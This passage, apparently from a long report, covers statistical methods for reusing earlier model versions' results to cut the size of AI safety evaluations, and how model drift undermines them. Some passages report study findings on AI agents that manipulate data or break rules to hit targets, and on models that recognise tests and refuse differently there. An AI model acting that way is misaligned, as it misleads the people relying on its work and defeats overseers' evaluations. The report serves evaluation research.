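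Developers rarely want to evaluate a random draw from the models they already know. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that treated the weakest half of the models as old and the strongest 30% as new. The table gives average errors in percentage points. GP-IRT is an established method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability.

| Method | Old and new alike, 50 questions | New models stronger, 50 questions | New models stronger, 200 questions |
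|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Residual correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression that had done so well now had about three times the error of a plain average. Using four times as many questions barely helped, because most of the error was bias. The regression had been fitted on weak models, and the relationship between answers and full scores was different for strong ones.

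Residual correction was the only method that still beat plain sampling on average, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. But its reduction in error fell from 30.4% with similar models to 12.6% with stronger ones. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so these reductions are equivalent to needing roughly 52% and 24% fewer questions. With stronger models and 200 questions, the reduction in error was 2.3%, equivalent to needing about 5% fewer questions.

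The decline at 200 questions probably has a different cause from the one Zhang and colleagues propose. They attribute it to the benchmark's size, because testing a larger share of the questions leaves fewer answers to predict. That explanation fits a score meant for a wider population of questions, but they measured error against the fixed benchmark, where testing a larger share also makes the plain average more accurate.

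They also conclude that plain sampling with twice as many questions beats every method, even when the models are alike, but their own averages don't fully support this. The regression had an error of 2.9 points with 50 questions, compared with 3.3 points for plain sampling with 100. Residual correction with 50 questions tied with plain sampling at 100. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, it beat plain sampling with twice the sample size on average, but did worse for the new models least similar to the old ones.

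### Choosing questions during the test

Wu and colleagues report a much larger saving from a method they call Factorized Active Querying. It combines residual correction with a more elaborate predictor and chooses each question based on the answers so far.

The predictor is a factor model, which gives every question a short list of numbers for the abilities it requires and every language model a matching list for its strengths. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score, which a logistic curve converts into the chance of a correct answer. The evaluator learns the questions' numbers from old models' results and then keeps them fixed. It uses the old models' average strengths as the first estimate for a new model and updates that estimate after each answer.

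The method favours questions whose results are hard to predict, because it can already predict most of the other results. Early in the test, it also favours questions that help estimate the new model's strengths. Every question in the bank has some chance of being selected.

Uneven selection would bias a simple average of the errors. Each draw therefore gives the estimate

(average of f over the bank) + (Y − f)/(N × c)

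where c is the probability with which the evaluator chose that question. If the question was three times as likely to come up as under uniform sampling, its error counts for a third as much. The final estimate is the average over all draws. Wu and colleagues proved that it is unbiased for the fixed bank however bad the factor model is, and that the usual 95% interval is valid in large samples.

The method was tested on results for 4,400 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The 2,200 models released first were treated as old and the next 2,200 as new. One question bank was MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test with 12,000 questions, and the other combined five benchmarks with 9,500 questions in total. Each new model answered between 2.5% and 25% of the questions in a bank.

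With complete records for the old models, the effective sample size was four to five times that of uniform sampling. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 1,500 questions gave the same precision as 7,515 uniformly sampled ones. This comparison overstates the saving at larger budgets, because uniform sampling without repeats leaves little uncertainty once it has covered much of a fixed question bank. In the MMLU-Pro example, it would match the method's precision with roughly 5,000 questions, so the saving is about threefold. The overstatement is negligible at the smallest budgets.

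The intervals' coverage was also close to 95% overall, falling short by less than a percentage point at the smallest budgets. Among the new models, coverage did not drift between earlier and later releases. This stability matters because Wu and colleagues learned the questions' numbers only from old models and never revised them.

The gains were smaller when the method had fewer old results to use. When Wu and colleagues gave it only 12% to 42% of the old results, it still clearly outperformed the alternatives. With 0.1%, it had only a small advantage, which disappeared at the two largest budgets. They also tried the method on GPQA, a science test, with no old GPQA results to train the factor model. They inferred the factor model's numbers for GPQA questions from similar MMLU-Pro questions, and the effective sample size was at most 1.32 times that of uniform sampling.

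The method also has practical drawbacks. It chooses one question at a time, which is awkward when human graders work in batches, and it handles only yes-or-no outcomes. An evaluator with incomplete records may also have to run extra questions on older models to tune the method. Wu and colleagues argue that evaluators can spread this extra work over repeated evaluations.

### Why the two gains differ

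Part of the gap between the studies comes from the units. Zhang and colleagues report reductions in error, while Wu and colleagues report effective sample size, which varies with the inverse square of the error. A 30.4% reduction in error therefore about doubles the effective sample size. In these units, Zhang and colleagues' gain is a factor of about two for similar models and 1.3 for stronger ones, compared with four to five for Wu and colleagues.

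The choice of new models is probably the main reason 1.3 differs from the other results. Zhang and colleagues split the models so that every new one was stronger than every old one. Wu and colleagues split by release date, and a later model need not be stronger. Many open models are also fine-tuned variants of the same base models, so a new release may closely resemble several old ones. The steady coverage Wu and colleagues found shows that the intervals remain valid for newer models, but not that the saving would hold after a large jump in ability.

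The studies also differed in how many old models they had and how they used the results. Wu and colleagues had 2,200 old models, while Zhang and colleagues could have as few as 42 on a benchmark in their second experiment. Zhang and colleagues fitted a new regression for each new model, with dozens of old models as covariates and only 50 answers as data. The factor model learns about the questions in advance, so the new answers are needed only to estimate a short list of the new model's strengths.

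Item choice accounts for some of the difference, but its effect is hard to separate from that of prediction quality. The strongest simpler method that Wu and colleagues tried used at most each question's average result among the old models. It had about twice the effective sample size of uniform sampling, and the full method roughly doubled that again. In another comparison, they kept the factor model but went through the questions in a fixed order, deciding only whether to test each one. The full method was more precise at small budgets, but the fixed-order procedure could match or beat it at larger ones.

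The difference in the number of questions allowed is a weaker explanation. Wu and colleagues allowed hundreds or thousands rather than 50, but in the other study the advantage of residual correction shrank as the number of questions rose.

A developer with two or three earlier versions is closest to the sparsest setting in Wu and colleagues' study, which kept 0.1% of the results from 2,200 models, or about two per question. The developer's own earlier versions may predict the new one better than two arbitrary models, since they share training data and methods. Even so, two earlier rounds are not enough to justify planning a safety test around a fivefold saving.

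### Other tests on newer models

In their survey of the wider field, Ling and colleagues recommend testing these methods on newly released models. Two other studies from 2026 did this by splitting models by release date, but neither provides the guarantee that residual correction does.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predict a model's scores on whole benchmarks from its scores on a few others. Their method, BenchPress, uses a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in which most entries are missing. For each of 27 newly released models, they trained BenchPress only on models released earlier. The median error was 9.20 points when they gave it one of the new model's scores, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

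The improvement is partly an artefact of the measure, which counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. The new models had as few as 21 known scores, so revealing ten could set nearly half of the errors to zero. The typical error on a skipped benchmark must therefore be larger than 2.57 points. In the invented example, where the whole effect is 8 points, a method with errors this large would be useful for deciding which tests to run but not for replacing a test.

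They also found that recent training models predicted results for the newest third of the models better than older training models did. A developer who keeps results from only one old round should therefore keep the latest.

The other study, *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), looked for a model's weak areas across eight multilingual benchmarks. Its method, DiagAnchor, tests representative questions from each area and applies the prediction error on a tested question to similar untested ones. The study held out the ten newest models and used 25 to 27 earlier ones as sources. With 5% of the questions, DiagAnchor's estimated ranking of areas had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ranking, compared with 0.68 for the best rival method. When the study split the models at random instead, DiagAnchor's correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.84.

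DiagAnchor did less well at estimating the overall score. Its error on the newest models was larger than the best rival's at both 5% and 10% of the questions. Even with randomly split models, its average error at 10% was 1.72 points, compared with 1.25 for plain random sampling. The tested questions are not a random sample, so the errors on them may not represent those on the rest of the benchmark. An evaluator could use such a method to find the harm categories where a new version is weakest, then estimate the safeguard's effect with a random sample.

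### Borrowing raters' reliability

An old round can also show how reliable the raters are. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this information when experts are too expensive to grade the new round. It describes each cheaper rater by two rates: sensitivity, the share of real violations that the rater flags, and specificity, the share of acceptable outputs that the rater passes. It estimates both from old items, some of which experts also graded, and then finds the violation rate that best explains the cheaper ratings in the new round.

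A second step uses covariates to reduce the variance of the estimate. If the new prompts differ by chance from the historical average in ways that predict the ratings, the method adjusts the estimate for that difference. The average comes from the large earlier round, so the new round doesn't need a large bank of prompts of its own.

Ruan and colleagues tried HERO on a technology company's evaluations of models that generate 3D objects. In the case study on defects, experts put the defect rate at about 24%, while a majority vote of the cheaper raters gave 11%. Correcting for reliability gave 30.2%, and adding the covariate step gave 28.8%. The typical error, including both bias and random variation, fell from 13.1 points with the majority vote to 8.0 with the full method.

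Most of the improvement came from lower bias. The majority vote was biased but stable, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The reliability correction raised the standard deviation to 7.0, and the covariate step then lowered it to 6.4. In the other case study, on safety, the method also had less bias and a smaller total error than the alternatives. Across both studies, covariates reduced the standard deviation by about 5 to 10%, equivalent to needing 10 to 19% fewer items for the same precision. Only the safety study used features of the prompts' wording, while the defect study used labels predicted by GPT-5.

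This HERO result is the closest to a safety test, and its saving from covariates is modest. It also depends on assumptions that a randomized comparison can partly avoid. HERO compares the new prompts with a historical average, so it needs the old and new prompts to have similar distributions. With random assignment, the evaluator can instead compare the prompts in the two arms with each other.

The reliability correction has a simple form when the evaluator wants a difference between arms. If a rater has sensitivity a and specificity s in both arms, the observed effect is

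(a + s − 1) × true effect

In the invented example, a rater with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% would observe compliance rates of 21.0% and 14.6%, so the effect would appear to be 6.4 points instead of 8. Dividing by 0.80 restores the correct size but doesn't recover the lost precision. Detecting the effect takes about 557 items per arm with this rater, compared with 326 with a perfect grader. The formula fails if the safeguard changes the style of the replies in a way that makes violations easier or harder to spot.

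The same raters should grade both arms. If the stricter raters grade mostly one arm, the safeguard will appear better or worse than it is. Ruan and colleagues found that two of the raters for one model did not grade the next, and that the others contributed different shares of the ratings.

### From one score to a difference between arms

When each item goes to only one arm, the saving for a single score carries over almost unchanged. The evaluator can apply residual correction to each arm and subtract:

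[average of f over the bank + treated average of (Y − f)] − [average of f over the bank + control average of (Y − f)]

The bank averages cancel, which leaves the same adjusted estimate that an evaluator gets by subtracting predictions in a randomized test. The evaluator does not need a larger bank. If the predictions explain the same share of the variance in both arms, the whole test shrinks by that share.

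The table applies the published savings to the invented example, which needs 326 items per arm without strata or predictions. It assumes that each saving would be the same in both arms of a safety test.

| Published result | Saving in items | Items per arm in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: similar models, 50 questions | 52% | 158 |
| Zhang and colleagues: stronger models, 50 questions | 24% | 249 |
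| Zhang and colleagues: stronger models, 200 questions | 5% | 311 |
| Wu and colleagues: complete history | 75–80% | 65–82 |
| Ruan and colleagues: covariates only | 10–19% | 264–294 |

The lowest numbers are the least likely to transfer. If differences in risk between requests account for 30% of the variance in each arm, uniform sampling needs at least 228 items per arm, even with perfect predictions. To use fewer, the evaluator would have to sample items unevenly, as Wu and colleagues do.

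When both arms instead receive the same items, the predictions cancel along with the bank averages, because f is identical for the two replies to each request. Knowing which requests are dangerous then saves nothing unless it also helps predict where the safeguard will make a difference.

Suppose old results explain 30% of the variance in control scores, and the safeguard cuts every request's risk by 40%. The predicted part of the control scores then has a variance of 0.30 × 0.16 = 0.048. The predicted part of the differences has a variance of 0.4² × 0.048 = 0.0077, about 6% of their total variance of 0.1356. Even with an unlimited bank, the predictions would save only about 10 of the 167 requests in the paired test.

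Pairing is usually better than testing separate items with predictions. For a given number of runs, pairing multiplies the variance by about 1 minus the correlation between the arms, while testing separate items with predictions multiplies it by about 1 minus the explained share. In the invented example, the correlation is 0.5 and the explained share is 0.3, so the paired test takes 334 runs and the unpaired test with predictions takes about 456. Both arms use the same underlying model, so they will usually resemble each other more than either resembles an older version. Old results are therefore most valuable for items that can go to only one arm.

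Fisch and colleagues allow for designs between these extremes, in which two models share some of their prompts. Their method, CollabEval, arranges all scores in a table of models and prompts, predicts the missing entries from the patterns in the rest, and applies residual correction. To estimate the difference between two models, it uses the shared prompts to measure how their scores vary together. Across five text-generation benchmarks, CollabEval made confidence intervals up to 30% narrower. At 30%, about half as many prompts would give the same precision as before. The gain for a safeguard could be smaller, because predictions for the two arms of one model would be similar and would largely cancel on shared prompts.

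Old rounds could still help a paired test by showing which requests to include, as they can when failures are rare. In the invented example, only the requests on which the two arms differ, about 14%, contribute to the estimated effect. If all such disagreements fell in one half of the bank in an earlier test of the safeguard, about 80 requests from that half would be enough instead of 167, provided the disagreements still fell in that half with the new version.

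## What similarity between versions means and how model drift breaks it

An old round reduces the number of new items needed only if its results help predict which requests the new version is likely to fail on. In the invented example, the drop in compliance from 26% to 20% doesn't increase the number of new items needed if the same requests are risky for both versions.

To make this exact, take one arm of one stratum and let m(x) be the average score of items with covariates x. The change between versions has two parts:

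new m(x) = old m(x) + c + g(x)

Here c is the average change over all items, and g(x) is the part of the change that depends on the covariates, so it averages zero. Covariate adjustment compares items with one another, so c drops out, but g changes the slopes. Borrowing works when g is small in every arm and stratum, meaning the same covariates predict the outcome in nearly the same way on both versions. The distance h in Gu and colleagues' condition measures g by adding up the gaps between old and new slopes.

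The table gives the chance of harmful help on four invented requests, without the safeguard, for an old version and two possible successors.

| Request | Old version | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | 28% | 14% | 12% |
| 3 | 12% | 6% | 60% |
| 4 | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Average | 26% | 13% | 26% |

Successor A halves every risk, so its risks correlate perfectly with the old ones. An evaluator who subtracted the old risks without rescaling them would gain nothing, because the slope would be twice as large as it should be. Re-estimating the slope restores the full benefit. Successor B has the same average risk as the old version, but the correlation is only 0.03, so the old risks are almost useless. An evaluator who compared only averages would wrongly conclude that the old results are more useful for B than for A.

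### Equal scores, equal ability and shared architecture

Developers usually describe a new version by its scores, its abilities and the model it was built from, but these aren't enough to tell whether it will fail on the same test items as the earlier version.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares old and new versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, question by question. When Meta updated Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy on 3,000 questions from the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell by only 0.6 points. But the new version missed 277 of the 951 questions that the old one had answered correctly, and correctly answered about 259 that the old one had missed.

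Version 0.3 of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model came out five months after version 0.2, with the same internal width and a slightly larger vocabulary. Its accuracy on the mathematics test MATH was 1.8 points higher, but it gave wrong answers to 55% of the questions that version 0.2 had answered correctly.

Equal ability is an even weaker guide to similarity in safety tests, which measure what a model chooses to do as well as what it can do. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents in 40 simulated workplaces where breaking a rule was the easy way to hit a target. Two of the tasks required almost the same work. In both, agents had to check whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and report the result. They manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission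 and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. The same models took both tasks, so differences in ability cannot explain the gap.

### Measuring similarity item by item

A simple measure of drift is the share of items on which two consecutive versions give different outcomes. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends using it to find requests to inspect, since a changed outcome may be an improvement.

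The share of requests on which two versions disagree needs a baseline, because outcomes also vary by chance. Suppose the new version complies with 20% of requests, and differences in risk between requests account for 30% of the variance in outcomes. Two runs of that version will then disagree on 2 × 0.16 × 0.7, or about 22%, of requests. If the old version complied with 26% and its results have a correlation of 0.3 with the new version's, the two versions disagree on about 25%. Most of that disagreement would occur even without the update. An evaluator can measure the baseline by running one version twice on the same requests.

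The average change in scores can hide changes on individual items because gains and losses cancel. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) compares this net change with the average size of the change per item, which counts gains and losses alike. For yes-or-no scores, the second measure is the share of items whose outcome differs. The paper applies both measures to an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median net change was 0.7 percentage points and the median per-item change was 6.8 points. That experiment changed the prompts and kept the models fixed, but the same arithmetic applies when the model changes.

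The most useful number for planning a test is the share of variance in the new scores that the old scores explain, because it directly determines how many fewer items the test needs. Sheng and Lu do not report this share, but it can be calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answers lost | Variance one old answer explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
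| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 29.1% | 34% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 24.7% | 17% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 55.2% | 12% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | GSM8K | +35.6 | 4.9% | 8% |

The share of correct answers that a new version loses is a poor guide to the value of old results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Gemma 2 still solved almost every problem its predecessor had solved, yet the old answers explain only 8% of the variance. Gemma 2 also solved about three quarters of the problems its predecessor had failed, so an old failure was a poor predictor of a new one. Even if Gemma 2 had lost no correct answers, the old answers would have explained only 17% of the variance.

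Across all five updates that Sheng and Lu treat as ordinary, one old answer explains between 17% and 34% of the variance on MMLU-Pro, more than the 9% that one old run explains in the invented example. But these are capability tests on small models, and each model always gave its most probable answer, which removes a source of chance variation. A safety test on sampled replies could well show less agreement.

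The old version's confidence can help predict which answers will carry over. On MMLU-Pro, when a lost answer was paired at random with a kept one, the old version was less confident in the lost answer 74% to 84% of the time. On HumanEval, a coding test, the figure was 44% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%, but each update had only 10 to 17 lost answers. Still, this is one more reason to run each request several times in the old round, since a request that got harmful help half the time is more likely to get a different result from the new version than one that got it every time.

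Only new results can show how similar the versions are. With a pilot of 100 requests and a true correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 0.09. The 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.48, so the old results could explain anywhere from 1% to 23% of the variance in the new ones. A pilot that small can hardly show whether an old round is useful.

### When the model changes

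The most harmless kind of drift is a uniform improvement. If an update made every request safer by the same number of points, no slope would change. That is rarely possible, because a request with a 2% risk cannot become 6 points safer. A proportional improvement is more plausible. If the drop from 26% to 20% came from cutting every risk by 23%, every slope would also shrink by 23%, and the role-play slope would fall from 0.30 to 0.23. The old slopes would then be 30% too steep, but using them uncorrected would lose only about 9% of the variance reduction. The old control rate and the safeguard's old effect would both overstate the new ones.

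Retraining can also move failures from one kind of request to another, so some slopes rise while others fall. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight model releases with harmful prompts. Between two generations of OpenAI's GPT models, the rate of harmful replies rose by 18% on prompts that included images and fell by 4% on prompts with text alone. The overall rate rose by 8%, but an evaluator who saw only that figure would miss that images had become a stronger predictor of failure.

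*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that only 1.4% to 7.9% of the failures found on one generation of Google's Gemma models carried over to another. This is partly to be expected, because a search aimed at one generation is bound to find some weaknesses specific to it.

New failures can also appear where the old version had few. Li, Fung and colleagues ran nine pairs of predecessor and successor models through the same 40 scenarios, each worded in two ways. The rate of serious rule-breaking rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. It fell in five other families, but none of those drops could be clearly distinguished from chance. So a new version can be less safe than the last, contrary to the usual expectation, and old controls won't always make a safeguard look better than it is.

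The GPT pair also shows that results from a model that rarely fails can predict little about its successor's results. GPT-5.1 broke the rules in about 5 of 80 runs and GPT-5.5 in 17, so at least 12 of GPT-5.5's failures came where GPT-5.1 had followed the rules. Even if GPT-5.5 had repeated all five of GPT-5.1's failures, the old results would have explained at most a quarter of the variance in the new ones.

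When old scores are close to zero or one, they contain almost no pattern that a new test can use. Claude Opus 4.5 broke the rules in one run out of 80 and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. The two versions look extremely similar on these scores, but a single failure is too little data to show which features make a scenario dangerous. The result for Opus 4.7 is also less precise than zero failures might suggest, since the upper confidence limit on the share of scenarios with a failure is 8.81%.

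A perfect score may come from a filter rather than the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a regularly updated safety benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 because a filter blocked the prompts before they reached the model. Those results don't show which prompts the models themselves would answer. If the next round tests the model without that filter, or with a looser one, the old round provides no slopes for it.

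A developer may also train the new version on requests from the old test, particularly those that exposed a failure. An item's history then no longer reliably predicts its current risk, because the requests that used to be most dangerous may now be the safest. Such training also changes what the test measures. Suppose the new version complies with 20% of fresh requests but only 5% of those it trained on, and the safeguard cuts both rates by 40%. If half the test consists of trained requests, the measured effect is −5 percentage points. That is the correct average for this mixture, but the effect on fresh requests is −8 points. Random assignment doesn't fix this, because both arms contain the same mixture.

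If the developer discloses which requests the new version was trained on, the evaluator can put them in their own stratum. *RADE* recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of old requests and a fresh set, which gives some protection even without disclosure. If the new version does much better on the old set than on the fresh one, and the old version didn't, one likely reason is that the new version was trained on the old requests.

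Models that recognize tests more often cause a similar problem. Suppose the new version identifies 30% of requests as part of a test and refuses all of them in both arms, and these requests are no riskier than the rest. Compliance falls from 20% to 14% without the safeguard and from 12% to 8.4% with it, so the measured effect is −5.6 points instead of −8. This looks like a uniform improvement to the evaluator. The slopes change too, most of all for features that make a request look artificial. Adding more new items of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The evaluator needs items that the model cannot distinguish from real use, which old results cannot supply.

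### When the safeguard or the test changes

A safeguard can interact differently with a new version even if the version's unprotected behaviour has hardly changed. A developer might train the new version to follow the instruction that used to serve as the safeguard, so that adding it would have little effect. Or the new version might respond more strongly to standing instructions than the old one did. In either case, the old control slopes may still be accurate for the new version even though the old effect and the treated-arm slopes are not.

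Li, Fung and colleagues' scenarios used two wordings of an instruction, and the results suggest how much an instruction's effect can vary between models. One wording ordered the agent to reach the target, and the other only described the target as desirable. The order raised the rate of rule-breaking from 27.5% to 45.0% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but GPT-5.5's rate was lower with the order (17.5%) than with the description (25.0%). Each comparison uses only 40 scenarios, so the reversal for GPT-5.5 could be chance, and the two models are not successive versions of one product. Still, an evaluator who used the order's effect on gpt-oss-120b to predict its effect on GPT-5.5 would expect a large increase, and GPT-5.5 showed none.

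A new grader or rubric changes the outcome being measured. Li, Fung and colleagues used four language models as judges and found that each pair agreed on whether a run was a serious violation between 86.5% and 95.1% of the time. Replacing one judge with another could therefore change up to 13.5% of the labels even if the model under test stayed the same. If the same new judge grades both arms, the new comparison is still fair by that judge's standard, but the old control rate and slopes describe a different outcome.

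Whether two versions count as similar can depend on which outcome the evaluator chooses. Between versions 4.6 and 5.1 of the GLM model, the rate of serious violations fell from 30.4% to 25.0%, a change within sampling error. But the average severity of the agents' behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 1.96 to 0.92, a change well outside sampling error.

A changed grader is the easiest kind of drift to fix if the developer has kept the old transcripts. The evaluator can have the new grader score them again, just as Li, Fung and colleagues had one panel judge both generations. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) reuse an automatic scorer's stored scores only if its rubric, deployed judge model and settings are unchanged. Recording all three lets a later evaluator tell whether the old scores need replacing.

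Changing the pool of items affects the old averages first. *AIR-BENCH Live* rewrote the prompts of an earlier benchmark and found that the new ones were harder on average and that scores dropped most for the more compliant models. A control rate or effect from the earlier prompts would therefore be off by an amount that depends on the model. Old slopes can still hold for a new mix of items if each covariate means the same thing. For example, a pool with more role-play requests need not change how much riskier role-play is than other requests.

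But an item's past results do not carry over to a rewritten version of it. In the agent scenarios, rewording only the target changed whether the agent committed a serious violation in 80 of 473 pairs of runs (17%). Some of those changes may be noise, but an evaluator who edits a request should treat it as new and predict its risk from its features.

In live traffic, the model and the items usually change together. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) compared model versions using 14,420 real conversations about health. Newer models served later conversations, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of when the conversations took place. Random assignment within the new round still gives a fair estimate of the safeguard's effect on current traffic, but the evaluator can't tell whether an old slope failed because the model changed or because users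 began asking different questions.

### Unannounced changes behind one model name

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows when the version changes. The best-known early evidence about hosted models comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who reported in 2023 that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June. The March and June versions were explicitly different, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) make clear in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, so *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) is wrong to present the drop as a change without a new version.

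Chauvin and colleagues looked for hidden changes. They sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which providers serve their models, and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged only shifts far outside an endpoint's normal range. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of which affected models with public weights, where users might expect the most stability. The researchers found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they watched.

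The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, an evaluator who returns to an endpoint after six months has about a one-in-three chance of finding it changed. The method costs an estimated $0.14 a year for hourly checks, and in laboratory tests it could detect a single step of further training. But it cannot show what changed or whether the change matters for safety, and only about 23% of the endpoints the researchers reached on one large gateway return the probabilities it needs.

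Sometimes the provider announces the change but keeps the name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A provider may also keep the weights fixed but change the system around them, including the standing instructions, the content filter, the numerical precision or the rule that decides which model handles a request. For instance, Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own service does not apply.

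This makes published safety scores hard to use as source data. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found that six publish safety comparisons between versions. Only Anthropic names the exact snapshot it evaluated, and some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. No developer gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests is the one in the safety report. The developer's own staff can keep records of which snapshot they tested, so they are much better placed than an outside evaluator to borrow from earlier results.

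A hidden change during a round can do more damage than one between rounds. If the evaluator runs the whole control arm first and the provider updates the model before the treated arm begins, the comparison mixes the effect of the update with the effect of the safeguard. Running both arms in one shuffled order prevents this, because an update then affects both arms about equally. The result is an average over the model before and after the update, but the comparison is still fair.

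### Whether old evidence applies by default

Because an old result can lose its meaning in so many ways, an evaluator might decide that evidence about one version does not count for the next. Reynolds gives the most careful version of this position. A result describes a particular system, population of cases, set of conditions, outcome and period. Reynolds calls applying it to anything else a "projection", and uses "projectibility" to mean whether the evidence supports that projection.

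The argument rests on a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that the same observations can fit incompatible predictions equally well. If role-play requests were dangerous for the old version, that fits both the claim that they are dangerous for this family of models and the claim that they were dangerous for that version only. More data from the old version cannot show which claim is true. The product's name cannot show this either, since Reynolds holds that "product names and version families don't establish continuity".

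In Reynolds's constructed example, a law firm tests a research assistant on 400 requests and finds it good enough for one kind of task. The claim that a later build would also be good enough is labeled "unresolved", meaning neither supported nor refuted, because nobody has observed the later build. The firm can freeze the system or agree in advance which changes will trigger a new test.

Taken strictly, this would seem to rule out any learning from experience, since every use of a system comes after the test. Reynolds avoids that conclusion by treating support as a matter of degree and by allowing background knowledge and replication to count as support. If the same slopes had held through several updates, that would be some evidence that they will hold through the next. The measurements on language models also suggest partial continuity, since old answers explain between 17% and 34% of the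 variance for new versions on MMLU-Pro.

The argument matters more when the evaluator pools old controls or old effects, because a wrong projection then biases the estimate. When old results serve as predictions in a randomized test, a wrong projection only reduces precision. The evaluator still takes a risk by planning a smaller test. If the predictions turn out to explain none of the variation in the new results, using 410 items instead of 580 lowers the chance of detecting the safeguard's effect from 80% to about 65%.

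Regulation contains an example of the opposite practice, in which a developer relies on a reference model. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Its Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to test their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer may skip this evaluation if it can demonstrate that the model is "similarly safe" to another model already shown to comply with the Code, or if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. The criteria for "similarly safe" include comparable performance on benchmarks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer also need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report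 if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

Such a rule is defensible because external evaluations are expensive and a minor variant of a well-tested model may pose no new danger. The rule also concerns whether a model is more dangerous overall, and average scores are relevant to that question, though not to whether slopes can be borrowed. But comparable benchmark scores are weak evidence that two models fail in the same places, as the Llama update showed, and a new failure in one narrow area may barely change an average.

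The exemption also relies on the old evidence much more than the transfer estimator does. A randomized test with borrowed slopes always includes new measurements of both arms, so the evaluator has a chance to notice that the versions differ. A developer who claims the exemption skips the external test that might have shown that the versions aren't similar.

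## What happens to the estimate when the correction fails, and what protects it

If the new version differs from the old one more than the evaluator expected, a randomized test that uses slopes estimated from earlier results still gives nearly the right effect on average, but it may need many more items than planned. The confidence interval can also be too narrow if the evaluator fits many slopes to few new results. Serious bias comes from other mistakes, such as using a different grader for each arm, and better slopes cannot remove it.

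### How wrong a borrowed slope can be

Take a single covariate, f, and let β be its right slope on the new version, meaning the slope that leaves the least variance. The evaluator uses a borrowed slope, b, instead. Because Cov(Y, f) = β Var(f), the variance of an adjusted score is

Var(Y − bf) = Var(Y) + Var(f) × b(b − 2β)

The adjustment reduces the variance only if b(b − 2β) is negative, so the borrowed slope b must lie between zero and 2β. The slope can be far too small, or nearly twice as large as it should be, and still help. At exactly twice the right size, it leaves the variance unchanged. If it is larger than that or has the wrong sign, it increases the variance.

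The evaluator gets a fraction 1 − (b/β − 1)² of the possible reduction. The table shows this fraction for the invented example, where the right slopes would explain 30% of the variance within strata.

| Borrowed slope ÷ right slope | Share of the possible reduction | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 410 |
| 0.5 or 1.5 | 75% | 450 |
| 0 or 2 | 0% | 580 |
| −0.5 or 2.5 | −125% | 800 |
| −1 or 3 | −300% | 1,100 |

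A slope of the right size but the wrong sign nearly doubles the number of items the test needs. The sign could be wrong if the developer trained the new version on the requests that had exposed failures. An evaluator who had planned for 410 items would then have about a 40% chance of detecting the safeguard's effect instead of 80%.

With several covariates, the borrowed slopes help if their combined predictions are closer to the best linear predictions than the plain stratum averages are. One bad slope does little harm if the others are good. In Gu and colleagues' synthetic depression trial, uncorrected old slopes raised the variance for nefazodone by 35%, while the best method cut it by 29%. If 29% was close to the largest cut any slopes could achieve, the old slopes' predictions were about 1.5 times as far from the best linear predictions as the stratum averages were.

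### Limiting the loss of precision

The simplest protection is to shrink the borrowed slopes. If they were right, halving them would increase the number of items needed in the invented example only from 410 to 450. If they had the wrong sign, halving them would reduce it from 1,100 to 800. Halved slopes also still help after more drift, as long as the right slope is more than a quarter of the old one.

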